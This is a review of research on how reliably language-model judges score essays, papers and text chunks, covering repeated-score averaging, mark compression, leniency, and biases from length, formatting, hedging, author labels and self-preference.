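An 8% gain from five repeats implies a c of about 0.82. Thirty repeats would then raise the correlation with human judgement by 10%, and more repeats would add little. If a single score has a correlation of 0.40, the limit is about 0.44.

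For real articles, averaging repeated scores usually improves the correlation, but not always. Averaging five scores improved it in all 16 comparisons in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025). *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) used up to 30 repeats and found that correlations rose in most fields, fell in a few arts and humanities fields, and might have kept rising with more repeats in some social sciences. These were rank correlations, which need not follow the formula exactly, because averaging also breaks ties between articles and can put them in the wrong order.

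Weighting each possible score by its token probability is a cheaper way to get the same information. Thelwall and Yang found that it gave the highest correlation of the methods they tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, though the improvement was small. They recommend averaging five weighted scores unless accuracy matters more than cost, in which case they suggest trying the average of many ordinary scores, such as 100. Asking ChatGPT to state its own percentages for the four scores worked badly. Its most common reply put the chance of a 3 at 40%, but more than 90% of its actual scores for the articles that received this reply were 3s.

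Varying the prompt often helps more than repeating it. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts on 2,780 articles that one researcher had scored, giving each prompt to Gemma 3 ten times per article. When a prompt asked for a whole number, repeating it changed the score only about 1% to 5% of the time, so there was little variation to average out.

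For Gemma, the study compared ten scores from one prompt with ten scores spread over three or four paraphrases of it. In one typical set of paraphrases, the correlation with the researcher's scores averaged 0.348 for single paraphrases and was 0.373 for the mixture. Excluding one set with many missing scores, the mixture had a higher correlation than the best single paraphrase in 11 of 15 sets. This is useful because nobody can identify the best paraphrase without human scores. The prompts that worked best for Gemma tended to be the worst for a small ChatGPT model, so a prompt that works for one model may not suit another.

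The other five models show larger gains. For DeepSeek R1, the average over all 58 prompts had a correlation of 0.417 with the researcher's scores, compared with 0.257 for the best single prompt. But only the Gemma comparison uses equal numbers of scores. The other models received each prompt only once, so the comparison is between an average of 58 scores and a single score. Repeating a single prompt 58 times and averaging the scores would probably have produced some of the gain.

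### Why repeatable scores can be biased

Adding two points to every score a judge gives would not change its G, Φ or standard error, because all three measure how the scores spread around the judge's own average.

A large error can remain after repeated scores are averaged. In *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024), ChatGPT scored the full text of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, 30 times each. Its averages correlated moderately strongly with the reviewers' scores, but their overall mean was 8.04, against 5.66 for the reviewers. Of 35 papers that reviewers scored at about 3, 32 had a ChatGPT average above 7. Random error can explain hardly any of that gap after 30 repeats.

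Scoring a text repeatedly also can't produce scores that the judge never gives. In more than 1.6 million replies about journal articles, Gemma 3 never gave an article fewer than 2 stars, although about 1% of the articles had a reference score of 1.

The judge with the most repeatable scores may still score far from the human marks. A single score from either Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was enough to reach Sunkavalli's threshold for repeatability, a coefficient of 0.80. But on average, Llama's scores were 30 points above the human reference and Sonnet's were 189 points below it.

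*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) had a model predict fans' ratings of an experience from what they wrote about it. Repeated predictions were identical 87% of the time and had a correlation of 0.992, so the study reasonably concludes that more runs would not close the gap between predicted and actual ratings. A model that gave every text a 7 would also be perfectly consistent, so this consistency doesn't support the study's further claim that the model measures something real.

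## Unbiasedness, and what studies of marked essays show

The average of a document's chunk scores converges to the document's true score only if the judge's errors on that document average zero. Studies of essay marking usually report the average error over a whole collection of essays. This is a weaker test, because that average can be zero even if the judge gets almost every essay wrong.

### Four claims about the average error

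Someone who calls a judge unbiased may be making any of four claims:

1. Its errors average zero over the whole collection.
2. Its errors average zero at each level of quality.
3. Its errors average zero for each kind of text and each group of authors.
4. Its errors average zero over texts that someone has picked because of their scores.

Suppose a judge gives each of 600 texts a mark out of 100, with 100 texts for each combination of kind and deserved mark. The table shows the judge's average errors.

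| Deserved mark | Essays | Lab reports | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +9 | +5 | +7 |
| 60 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 70 | −5 | −9 | −7 |
| All levels | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The errors average zero over the 600 texts, so the first claim is true. The second is false, because texts that deserve a 50 get 7 points too many and texts that deserve a 70 get 7 too few. The third is false because essays gain 2 points on average and lab reports lose 2. A lab report that deserves a 70 loses 9 points, an error that the overall average does not show.

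A judge can match both the average and the spread of the correct marks and still be biased at some levels of essay quality. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards the same five marks in reverse order has errors of +8, +4, 0, −4 and −8.

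Even if the first three claims all hold, a judge's errors may not cancel within a single document. A judge might add 5 points to texts written in short sentences and take 5 from texts written in long ones. If both styles are equally common at every level and in every category that a researcher compares, the errors average zero in each. Still, evidence for the second and third claims is much more informative about a particular document than evidence for the first.

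### Choosing texts by their scores

The fourth claim usually fails for a judge with random error, even if the other three are true. Suppose 20 texts all deserve a 7, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The text with the highest score is the one with the most favourable error. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 7 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 7.93. That is about 0.93 too high, although the judge is unbiased on each text.

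| Equally good texts to choose from | Average overstatement of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

The effect is smaller when the texts differ in quality, because the highest-scoring text is then more likely to be one of the best. If the deserved scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 20 scores overstates its text's quality by 0.42 on average.

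A new score for the chosen text avoids this effect if the judge's errors change from call to call. If the judge gives the same score every time, rescoring repeats the overstatement, and a different marker is needed to reveal it.

Choosing between prompts has the same problem. If someone tries many prompts on a set of essays and keeps the one with the smallest errors, part of its lead is luck, and its errors on other essays are likely to be larger.

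### How closely three models matched university marks

Corsi and colleagues avoided this problem by using 153 of their 761 psychology assignments to choose prompts and the other 608 to test them. The assignments came from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them without examples of marked work.

There were 27 prompts, one for each combination of three choices:

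- **Guidance:** no rubric, short descriptions of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Calibration:** no information, the share of assignments in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Procedure:** mark directly, consider each criterion first, or choose a degree class first.

The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the squared gaps between human and machine marks with the gaps that would result from pairing the same marks at random:

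kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired marks) / (average squared gap under random pairing).

A kappa of 1 means the marks are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. Kappa falls if the machine ranks the assignments differently, gives higher or lower marks on average, or spreads its marks more or less widely. For example, if a machine ranks every assignment correctly and has the right mean but only half the spread, kappa is 0.8. Corsi and colleagues measured the gaps between marks in steps along the list of marks in use.

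The table gives the results on the 608 held-out assignments. The best kappa at each university came from averaging the three models. The rank correlations, shares and errors are for an average that gives more weight to models with smaller errors on the first 153 assignments. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| University | Assignments | Best kappa | Rank correlation | Same degree class | Typical error | Typical error if every assignment got the average mark |
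|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.68 | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.48 | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Met | 364 | 0.345 | 0.39 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the human marks. At Nottingham and Manchester Met, the models did little better than a marker who gives everyone the university's average, partly because their marks were more than 2 points too low on average. Without that constant error, the typical error at Nottingham would be 6.3. At Cambridge, the rank correlation is within the range that other studies have found between human markers.

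Manchester Met's marks are more spread out than Cambridge's, so more of its assignments have marks far from the middle, where the models do worst. But this accounts for only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point gap in average absolute error between the two universities. Even on assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average absolute error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The study cannot show whether the cause is the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

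### Compression, leniency and severity

A judge is lenient if its average error is positive and severe if negative. Compression is a separate fault, in which weak texts score too high and strong ones too low. All three models showed it at all three universities.

| Human mark | Average error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

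When two assignments were 10 points apart in their human marks, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The standard deviation of the machine marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. OPRAISE reports that human and AI marks agree on average at marks between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

Such a judge looks lenient when it marks a weaker class and severe when it marks a stronger one. If its slope is 0.27, as it is for the average of the three models, and its crossing point is 60, it would give a class that averages 50 about 7 points too many and a class that averages 70 about 7 too few.

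*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger compression in marks for bioscience essays at Cardiff. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year essays on seven criteria. In the fitted model, a 1-point rise in the human mark went with a rise of only 0.038 points in the machine mark. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the machine, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67.

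Leniency and compression can also vary separately. Kay and colleagues tried four ways of prompting each version. The average overall mark ranged from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it, but the spread was narrower than the human spread in all eight cases. Both versions were most lenient, and compressed the marks most, when they had only the rubric and marked the essays one after another in a single conversation. Supplying human marks, with or without feedback, helped modestly and inconsistently.

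Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) draws a general conclusion from this study, but the study covers only two versions of one product and 50 essays, each with a single human marker. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing the models with a consensus of several markers instead.

Some judges compress scores much less. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on three large collections of essays. With a detailed rubric, Llama 3.1 70B scored 24,728 American school essays from 1 to 6 with an average error of −0.05. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.91, close to the human 1.01, and kappa was 0.60. But these figures imply that the model's score rises by only about 0.55 points, on average, for each additional point in the human score, so a nearly correct spread doesn't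 mean that weak and strong essays get the right scores.

The same model's average error was even closer to zero, at +0.02, when it scored the content of another collection of essays, written by learners of English. This was because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Its scores were still off by an average of 0.72 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

### How much of the compression is real

Some of the apparent compression comes from random error in the human marks. If the correlation between markers is 0.47, even an error-free judge would have a slope of only 0.47.

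That correlation is the lowest in the published range for compulsory psychology units, and the models' slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 are well below it. Dividing the observed slope by the correlation between markers estimates the slope against deserved marks. For the average of the three models, this is 0.27/0.47 ≈ 0.57 at the low end of the range and 0.27/0.93 ≈ 0.29 at the high end. If one essay deserved 10 more points than another, its machine mark would therefore be about 3 to 6 points higher. The estimate assumes that the human markers' random errors are unrelated to the models' errors.

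For the Cardiff essays, correcting for a correlation of 0.47 between markers would raise the slope only from 0.04 to 0.08, so unreliable human marks can't plausibly explain why the slope is so close to zero.

Averaging chunk scores does not remove this compression. If a judge with a slope of 0.57 and a crossing point of 60 scored a report whose chunks all deserved an 80, the average would approach 71 as the number of chunks grew. Nobody has shown that judges treat chunks of a report like complete student essays, but compression in essay marks is some reason to expect it in chunk scores. The bias forced by the ends of the scale can add to it.

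### Kinds of text and groups of authors

Errors can also differ between kinds of text. At Manchester Met, the average of the three models was 6.0 points too low on research and lab reports but only 1.4 too low on coursework essays. Gemini was almost exactly right on the essays on average but under-marked the reports, so a university that tested it only on essays would miss the error. Corsi and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but all three models under-marked the reports by similar amounts.

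Kucia and colleagues found that bias differed widely between criteria in 6,482 essays by English learners. With a short prompt that only named the criteria, Llama 3.1 70B's average error on a scale of 1 to 5 was −0.12 for cohesion, but −1.04 for grammar and −1.05 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. The average absolute errors for grammar and conventions were 1.06 and 1.08, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. One possible reason is that the prompt did not say the writers were learners. Human raters often allow for this, while a model may apply the standard it would use for a native speaker.

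In the same collection, five essays were usually enough to detect a bias. Detecting the school-essay bias of −0.05 took 515 essays in one part of that collection and 1,460 in another. These minimums are somewhat too low, because Kucia and colleagues enlarged each sample in steps and stopped as soon as the result was significant, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. A sample large enough to show that a judge is severe may also be too small to show how severe.

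Writing style can also affect marks. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, errors and length. Human marks correlated reliably with 5 of them, and the average of the models' marks with 20. Together, the features and the university explained 11% of the variance in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from every model but had no detectable relation to human marks.

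Human marks contain more random error, so they are harder to predict from anything. But even if the correlation between markers is as low as 0.47, the features would explain only about 24% of the variance in deserved marks, still less than for any of the models.

The pattern varies across sets of essays. At Nottingham, most features were no more closely related to machine marks than to human ones. Among the American school essays, length had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with Llama's. Among the English learners' essays, length was more closely correlated with Llama's scores (0.33) than with human scores (0.18). Such correlations cannot show that a model rewards length or complex sentences for their own sake, because better students may also write at greater length and in more complex sentences. Tests that change only one feature can separate the two explanations.

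### Errors that repeats and panels leave in place

Corsi and colleagues chose 165 of the assignments to cover the full range of marks and had each model mark them five times. The standard deviation of repeated marks was 0.05 points or less for Claude and Gemini, and 0.73 points for GPT-5.4, which gave 87% of the assignments the same degree class all five times. Since the typical error was 7 to 10 points, averaging repeated marks could remove hardly any of it.

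Combining different models didn't help much either. None of the four methods, which included the mean, the median and the weighted average, reliably beat the best single model at any university. At Cambridge, for example, the weighted average had a kappa of 0.607, while GPT-5.4 alone had 0.609.

Averaging the models' scores reduced the typical error only slightly, from about 9.6 points for single models to 9.3 for their mean, because the models made similar errors. The correlations between their errors were 0.90 to 0.93. When three equally large errors have a correlation of 0.92, averaging them should reduce the typical error by 3%, which is close to the actual reduction. If the errors were independent, the reduction would be 42%.

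Part of this correlation arises because the researchers subtracted the same human mark from every model's mark. After they removed the influence of the human mark, the correlations were still 0.74 to 0.78. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the remaining correlation could come from human markers' mistakes, which look like an error shared by all the models.

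Agreement between models was a poor guide to accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester Met, where the models were furthest from the human marks. Averaging was still useful because it did nearly as well as the best single model at each university, and nobody could have known in advance which model that would be.

### Prompts and fitted corrections

Each model had a different best prompt. Gemini's typical error on the first 153 assignments ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Supplying the full rubric helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average miss by 1.3 points. Telling the models how many assignments usually fall in each degree class helped Claude and Gemini a little. Warning them against bunching marks in the middle helped none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate.

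Corsi and colleagues also used the first 153 assignments to fit two corrections, which they applied to the other 608. The first adds the same number of points to every mark. It transferred well for Claude, whose marks were the most severe. Adding 3.9 points cut its average miss from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised kappa from 0.393 to 0.459. GPT-5.4 and the weighted average gained less, and Gemini, which started with the least bias, showed no reliable improvement.

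Adding a constant to every score can correct the average error of a collection but not compression. If the three models' average score were 2.5 points higher for every assignment, the average error would be close to zero, but assignments with human marks below 50 would be scored about 14 points too high instead of 11.6.

The second correction stretches the marks so that their mean and spread match those of the human marks. It raised Claude's kappa further, to 0.491, but increased its average miss to 7.58, worse than with no correction. Stretching moves the marks of weak and strong assignments apart, but it enlarges every other error by the same factor.

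A short calculation shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.47 with machine marks, about the same as for the average of the three models. If the machine marks have the same mean and spread as the human marks, the typical error is 10 × √(2(1 − 0.47)) ≈ 10.3. The best straight-line correction reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 − 0.47²) ≈ 8.8, but it also shrinks the spread of the machine marks to 0.47 of the human spread.

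Some compression is therefore appropriate when a marker cannot tell good work from bad very well and the aim is to keep errors small. The marker can reduce compression without making larger errors elsewhere only by getting better at telling the assignments apart.

### Trained scorers in French certification

The most favourable results come from the Test de connaissance du français, a French language exam that places candidates on six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of scorer, each time using 80% of a collection of 27,683 essays from the exam.

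The best of these scorers starts with CamemBERT, a French language model trained on marked essays to assign a probability to each of the six levels. A second program combines these probabilities with measurements of the writing, such as error frequency and vocabulary variety, and chooses a level. None of these scorers is a judge in the sense of a model that follows written instructions.

Wilkens and colleagues tested the scorers on 961 other essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people. They compared the best scorer and two randomly chosen raters per essay with the level derived from the whole group.

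| | Kappa | Exact level | Within one level | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | 0.92 | 67% | 99% | 0.37 |
| First human rater | 0.88 | 59% | 96% | 0.58 |
| Second human rater | 0.89 | 65% | 96% | 0.51 |

The scorer did better than either single rater on every measure, although the comparison slightly favours the raters because their ratings helped to determine the reference level. The result doesn't show that the scorer is better than a group of raters, since the group supplied the reference level.

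In the 961 essays, Wilkens and colleagues found no bias in the scorer by gender, task or the language candidates normally use. In the larger collection, some of the scorers showed small biases by language and task, but only on essays whose two raters had disagreed by two levels.

Averages over such groups can still hide errors on unusual candidates. One candidate wrote "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag) and made many similar mistakes. Human raters recognised the fluency and sentence structure of level B1, but the scorer gave the essay an A1. Another candidate typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French reader could easily ignore this substitution, but the scorer could not. The organisation that runs the exam has begun to use automated scoring alongside human raters, who can also spot off-topic answers.

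Even this scorer compressed the levels somewhat. In the larger collection, it tended to score essays at B2 and below too high and those at C1 and C2 too low. It put about 56% of C2 essays at C1 and only about 40% at the correct level.

### Why the results differ

Such disagreement is typical of research on essay scoring. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 38 studies for which they recorded it, and many results fell below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and collection of essays. Some studies report only their best result and others an average, so part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they report results. Most of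 the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and only seven looked at essays that test knowledge of a subject.

Training is an obvious difference between the French exam and the British universities. The French scorers learned from thousands of essays how that exam's raters assign levels. Corsi and colleagues gave their models no marked examples, to test how well a general-purpose model marks when a lecturer simply asks it to. A model trained on many local assignments might do much better, but it would need far more marked work than most university modules produce.

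The tasks differ too. Errors and vocabulary are good indicators of someone's level of French, and a computer can measure both, but the quality of a psychology argument is harder to measure. Yeadon and colleagues compared tasks within a single subject, physics, using five models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The correlations between the models' rankings and the human rankings were above 0.6 for answers to structured questions, above 0.83 for scientific plots made with code, and close to zero for essays.

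Adding marking guidance did not improve the ranking of the essays. When the models saw example essays with their marks, their average mark moved close to the human average, and their marks became less spread out than the human ones. The ranking still did not improve, so the models had learned what marks to give without getting better at judging which essays deserved them. Not every judge compresses its marks, since without examples the models' marks were more spread out than the human ones.

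These results suggest that models mark best when the criteria are easy to check, such as whether a derivation reaches the right result or a plot has labelled axes, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Older AI models had written the answers to the structured questions, and these answers ranged from wrong to fully correct. The essays may have been much closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank. There were also only 55 essay scripts, each containing five short essays, so a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.27. Yeadon and colleagues add that unreliable human marks limit what any such comparison can show.

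Kappa depends heavily on how much the essays vary in quality. The French scorer's kappa of 0.92 and mean squared error of 0.37 imply that the levels had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the spread of both the human and the machine levels were halved and the errors stayed the same size, kappa would fall to 0.68. An exam that covers everyone from beginners to near-native speakers therefore produces higher agreement than a single university course, even if the scorer is no more accurate.

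The studies also differ in how reliable their reference marks are. The 961 French essays had at least nine ratings each, while the Cardiff essays had one mark each. Wilkens and colleagues tested the same scorer against two sets of reference levels. In the larger collection, where the reference level depended mainly on two raters, the scorer appeared weak at C2. Its C2 results were much better against levels set by larger groups of raters, which suggests that many of its apparent errors there came from the human ratings.

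## Experiments that change one feature of a text

Comparing a judge's scores with human marks mixes the judge's errors with the markers' errors. Researchers can avoid this by giving the judge two versions of a text that differ in a single feature, such as the author's name. The expected difference between the two scores is the difference in quality plus the difference in the judge's bias.

If changing one feature of a text doesn't affect its quality, any systematic difference in score is bias. Nobody has to know the true score, and random error averages out over many pairs of versions. But the result is only the difference between the judge's biases on the two versions. If a judge scores a paper one point lower when it is attributed to an unknown university, the judge may be too harsh on that version, too generous to the other, or wrong about both.

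The weak point of these experiments is the assumption that the change doesn't affect the text's quality. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), language models rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR, and every AI reviewer raised its score more often than it lowered it. Some of those increases may be deserved. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity. Experiments that change only a label avoid this problem because the text stays the same.

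When a document is scored in chunks, a feature's effect on the average score also depends on the share of chunks that have it. If a share p of the chunks have the feature and it shifts each of their scores by δ points, the average shifts by pδ, however many chunks there are. For example, a bulleted list that adds 0.4 points to one chunk in 40 raises the average by 0.01, while a style that adds 0.4 points to every chunk raises it by 0.4. Most of the experiments used complete texts, so the effect on a chunk could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

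Researchers described most of these effects in early judges, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews that history. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that judges favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues then linked the preference for a model's own text to its ability to recognise that text, and Ye and colleagues catalogued a wider range of biases. Some of these effects have since become much weaker in many models.

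### Length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The judges could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer answer minus how often it preferred the shorter one. The last column shows the same measure for a second set of pairs with identical content but different formatting.

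| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

There were only 50 pairs, so the small negative values for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance. All five judges could recognise missing content. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, they chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs.

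Padding can add useful explanation, so judges may be partly right to prefer longer answers. Repeating a text adds length without adding information. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) duplicated the full text of 100 companies' climate disclosures, and the scores stayed about the same. But repetition arguably makes a text worse, so a judge that ignores it may be making a different mistake. The scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) generally lowered its scores for duplicated text and did not reward meaningless padding.

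A precise marking standard may also prevent length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges mark answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, using the official answers where these existed. Longer answers to the same question got higher scores (correlations of 0.6 to 0.7), but when Lin compared the writers with each other, there was no sign that the judges rewarded length itself. Correlations from ordinary texts, such as the rise in AI reviewers' scores with paper length in *MMReview* (2025), can mislead in the same way.

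Cutting documents into chunks of equal length hides their total length from the judge, so a judge that scores longer texts higher can't favour a document for its length alone. Padding is harder to deal with, because a padded report has more chunks with less content in each. A judge that scores wordy text as thorough will overrate every padded chunk.

### Formatting and confident language

Soumik's formatting pairs compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In this small sample, any advantage that the human readers saw in markdown explains less than half of the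 four judges' preference for it.

Tone can affect scores too. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each of 504 ICLR submissions in a confident version and a hedged one. For example, the confident version has "poses a clear methodological challenge" where the hedged one has "appears challenging". Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

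| Reviewer | Average, confident | Average, hedged | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers and only the hedged version of 3%.

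The effect seems to be mainly a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Some of the penalty may be justified, because so much hedging can make a paper harder to read, and a reader may take it as a sign of weaker evidence. The hedged versions also scored lowest on factual consistency in automatic checks (0.895, where 1 is perfect), although the checks showed that the scientific content was largely the same.

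An author's tone usually runs through the whole document, so averaging chunk scores doesn't remove its effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.49, larger than the 0.4 gap between its two averages. If independent chunk scores varied as much, averaging 40 of them would reduce the random error to about 0.08 points but leave the gap unchanged.

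### Stated authors and sources

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested the effect of labelling a text as human or machine writing. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. People and 13 language models then chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style.

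| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 49% |
| Correct | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped | 62% | 64% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34 percentage points and the people's by 14. The original labels named Queneau, whose reputation could explain part of the effect, but neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") had a similar effect on the models. The effect on the models also persisted at a temperature of zero.

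Telling a judge that it wrote the text has the opposite effect. Chae and colleagues had ten models score sets of story elements from 1 to 7, with each set labelled as the work of either the judge or "another language model". The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who wrote it. For research proposals scored from 1 to 10, labelling them as the judge's own raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. This matters for systems in which a model revises and scores its own drafts.

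Reputation also affects scores. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 ICLR papers and changed the stated university. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the version from a highly ranked university higher in 25% of comparisons and lower in 7%. Llama 3.1 70B gave both versions the same whole-number score in 97% of comparisons, but its probability-weighted mean was higher for the highly ranked university in 57% and lower in 28%. The mean therefore showed a preference that the whole-number scores did not, though it may be tiny, because these percentages measure how often the mean differed and not by how much. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a model gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores in every field when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship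 bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, also found authorship bias when they attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts.

Even a filename can affect a score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models score the writing in four of Popov's own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The filename in the prompt was neutral or named a person or a language model, as in "Document_from_Claude.md". Each model scored each text 152 times under each filename, for a total of 10,944 scores.

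The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the effects on some texts were larger. Gemini 4 Argon scored texts "from Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than the same texts "from Sergey", but it scored one text 0.24 points higher with "Chen" and another 0.35 points lower. The largest gap between two filenames for a single text was 0.85 points, in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores. In a second study, with 90 machine-written texts, all three models scored texts that named a language model 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average than texts that named a person.

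The effect of averaging chunks on such a bias depends on whether the bias varies within a document. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Popov's estimates from the first study imply that label effects have a part common to all texts, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, and a part specific to each text, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If each of 40 chunks behaved like a separate text, the specific part would shrink to 0.22/√40 ≈ 0.03 and the common part would remain. If all the chunks behaved like one text, neither part would shrink, and the typical effect on the document's average would be √(0.11² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.25 points. Nobody has tested which case is closer to the truth.

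Label bias is the easiest kind to prevent, because the program can leave names, institutions and filenames out of the prompt. But acknowledgements and references to the author's earlier work can still reveal who wrote a chunk.

### A judge's own writing

A judge can score its own writing highly because it is biased or because the writing is good. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own unlabeled sets of story elements 1.09 points higher than other models' unlabeled sets. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, so at least part of Kimi's preference was probably correct.

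Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by looking at cases in which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's. A preference for its own answer is then a mistake, but it might be one that the judge would make about anyone's answer, because a model that can't answer a question often can't recognise the right answer either. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

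self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

On reading-comprehension questions with known answers, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of the models were small or are now old, and the questions with known answers were about reading, mathematics and code, so the results may not carry over to judgements of prose.

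To remove the models' own prose, Chae and colleagues had each of ten models choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat this 30 times. No judge could therefore recognise its own wording. They then adjusted the scores for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's choices. Across all ten judges, the remaining self-preference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but it was no longer significant in an analysis that let the effect differ between judges. Without two judges that gave nearly every set similar scores, it was 0.003 points.

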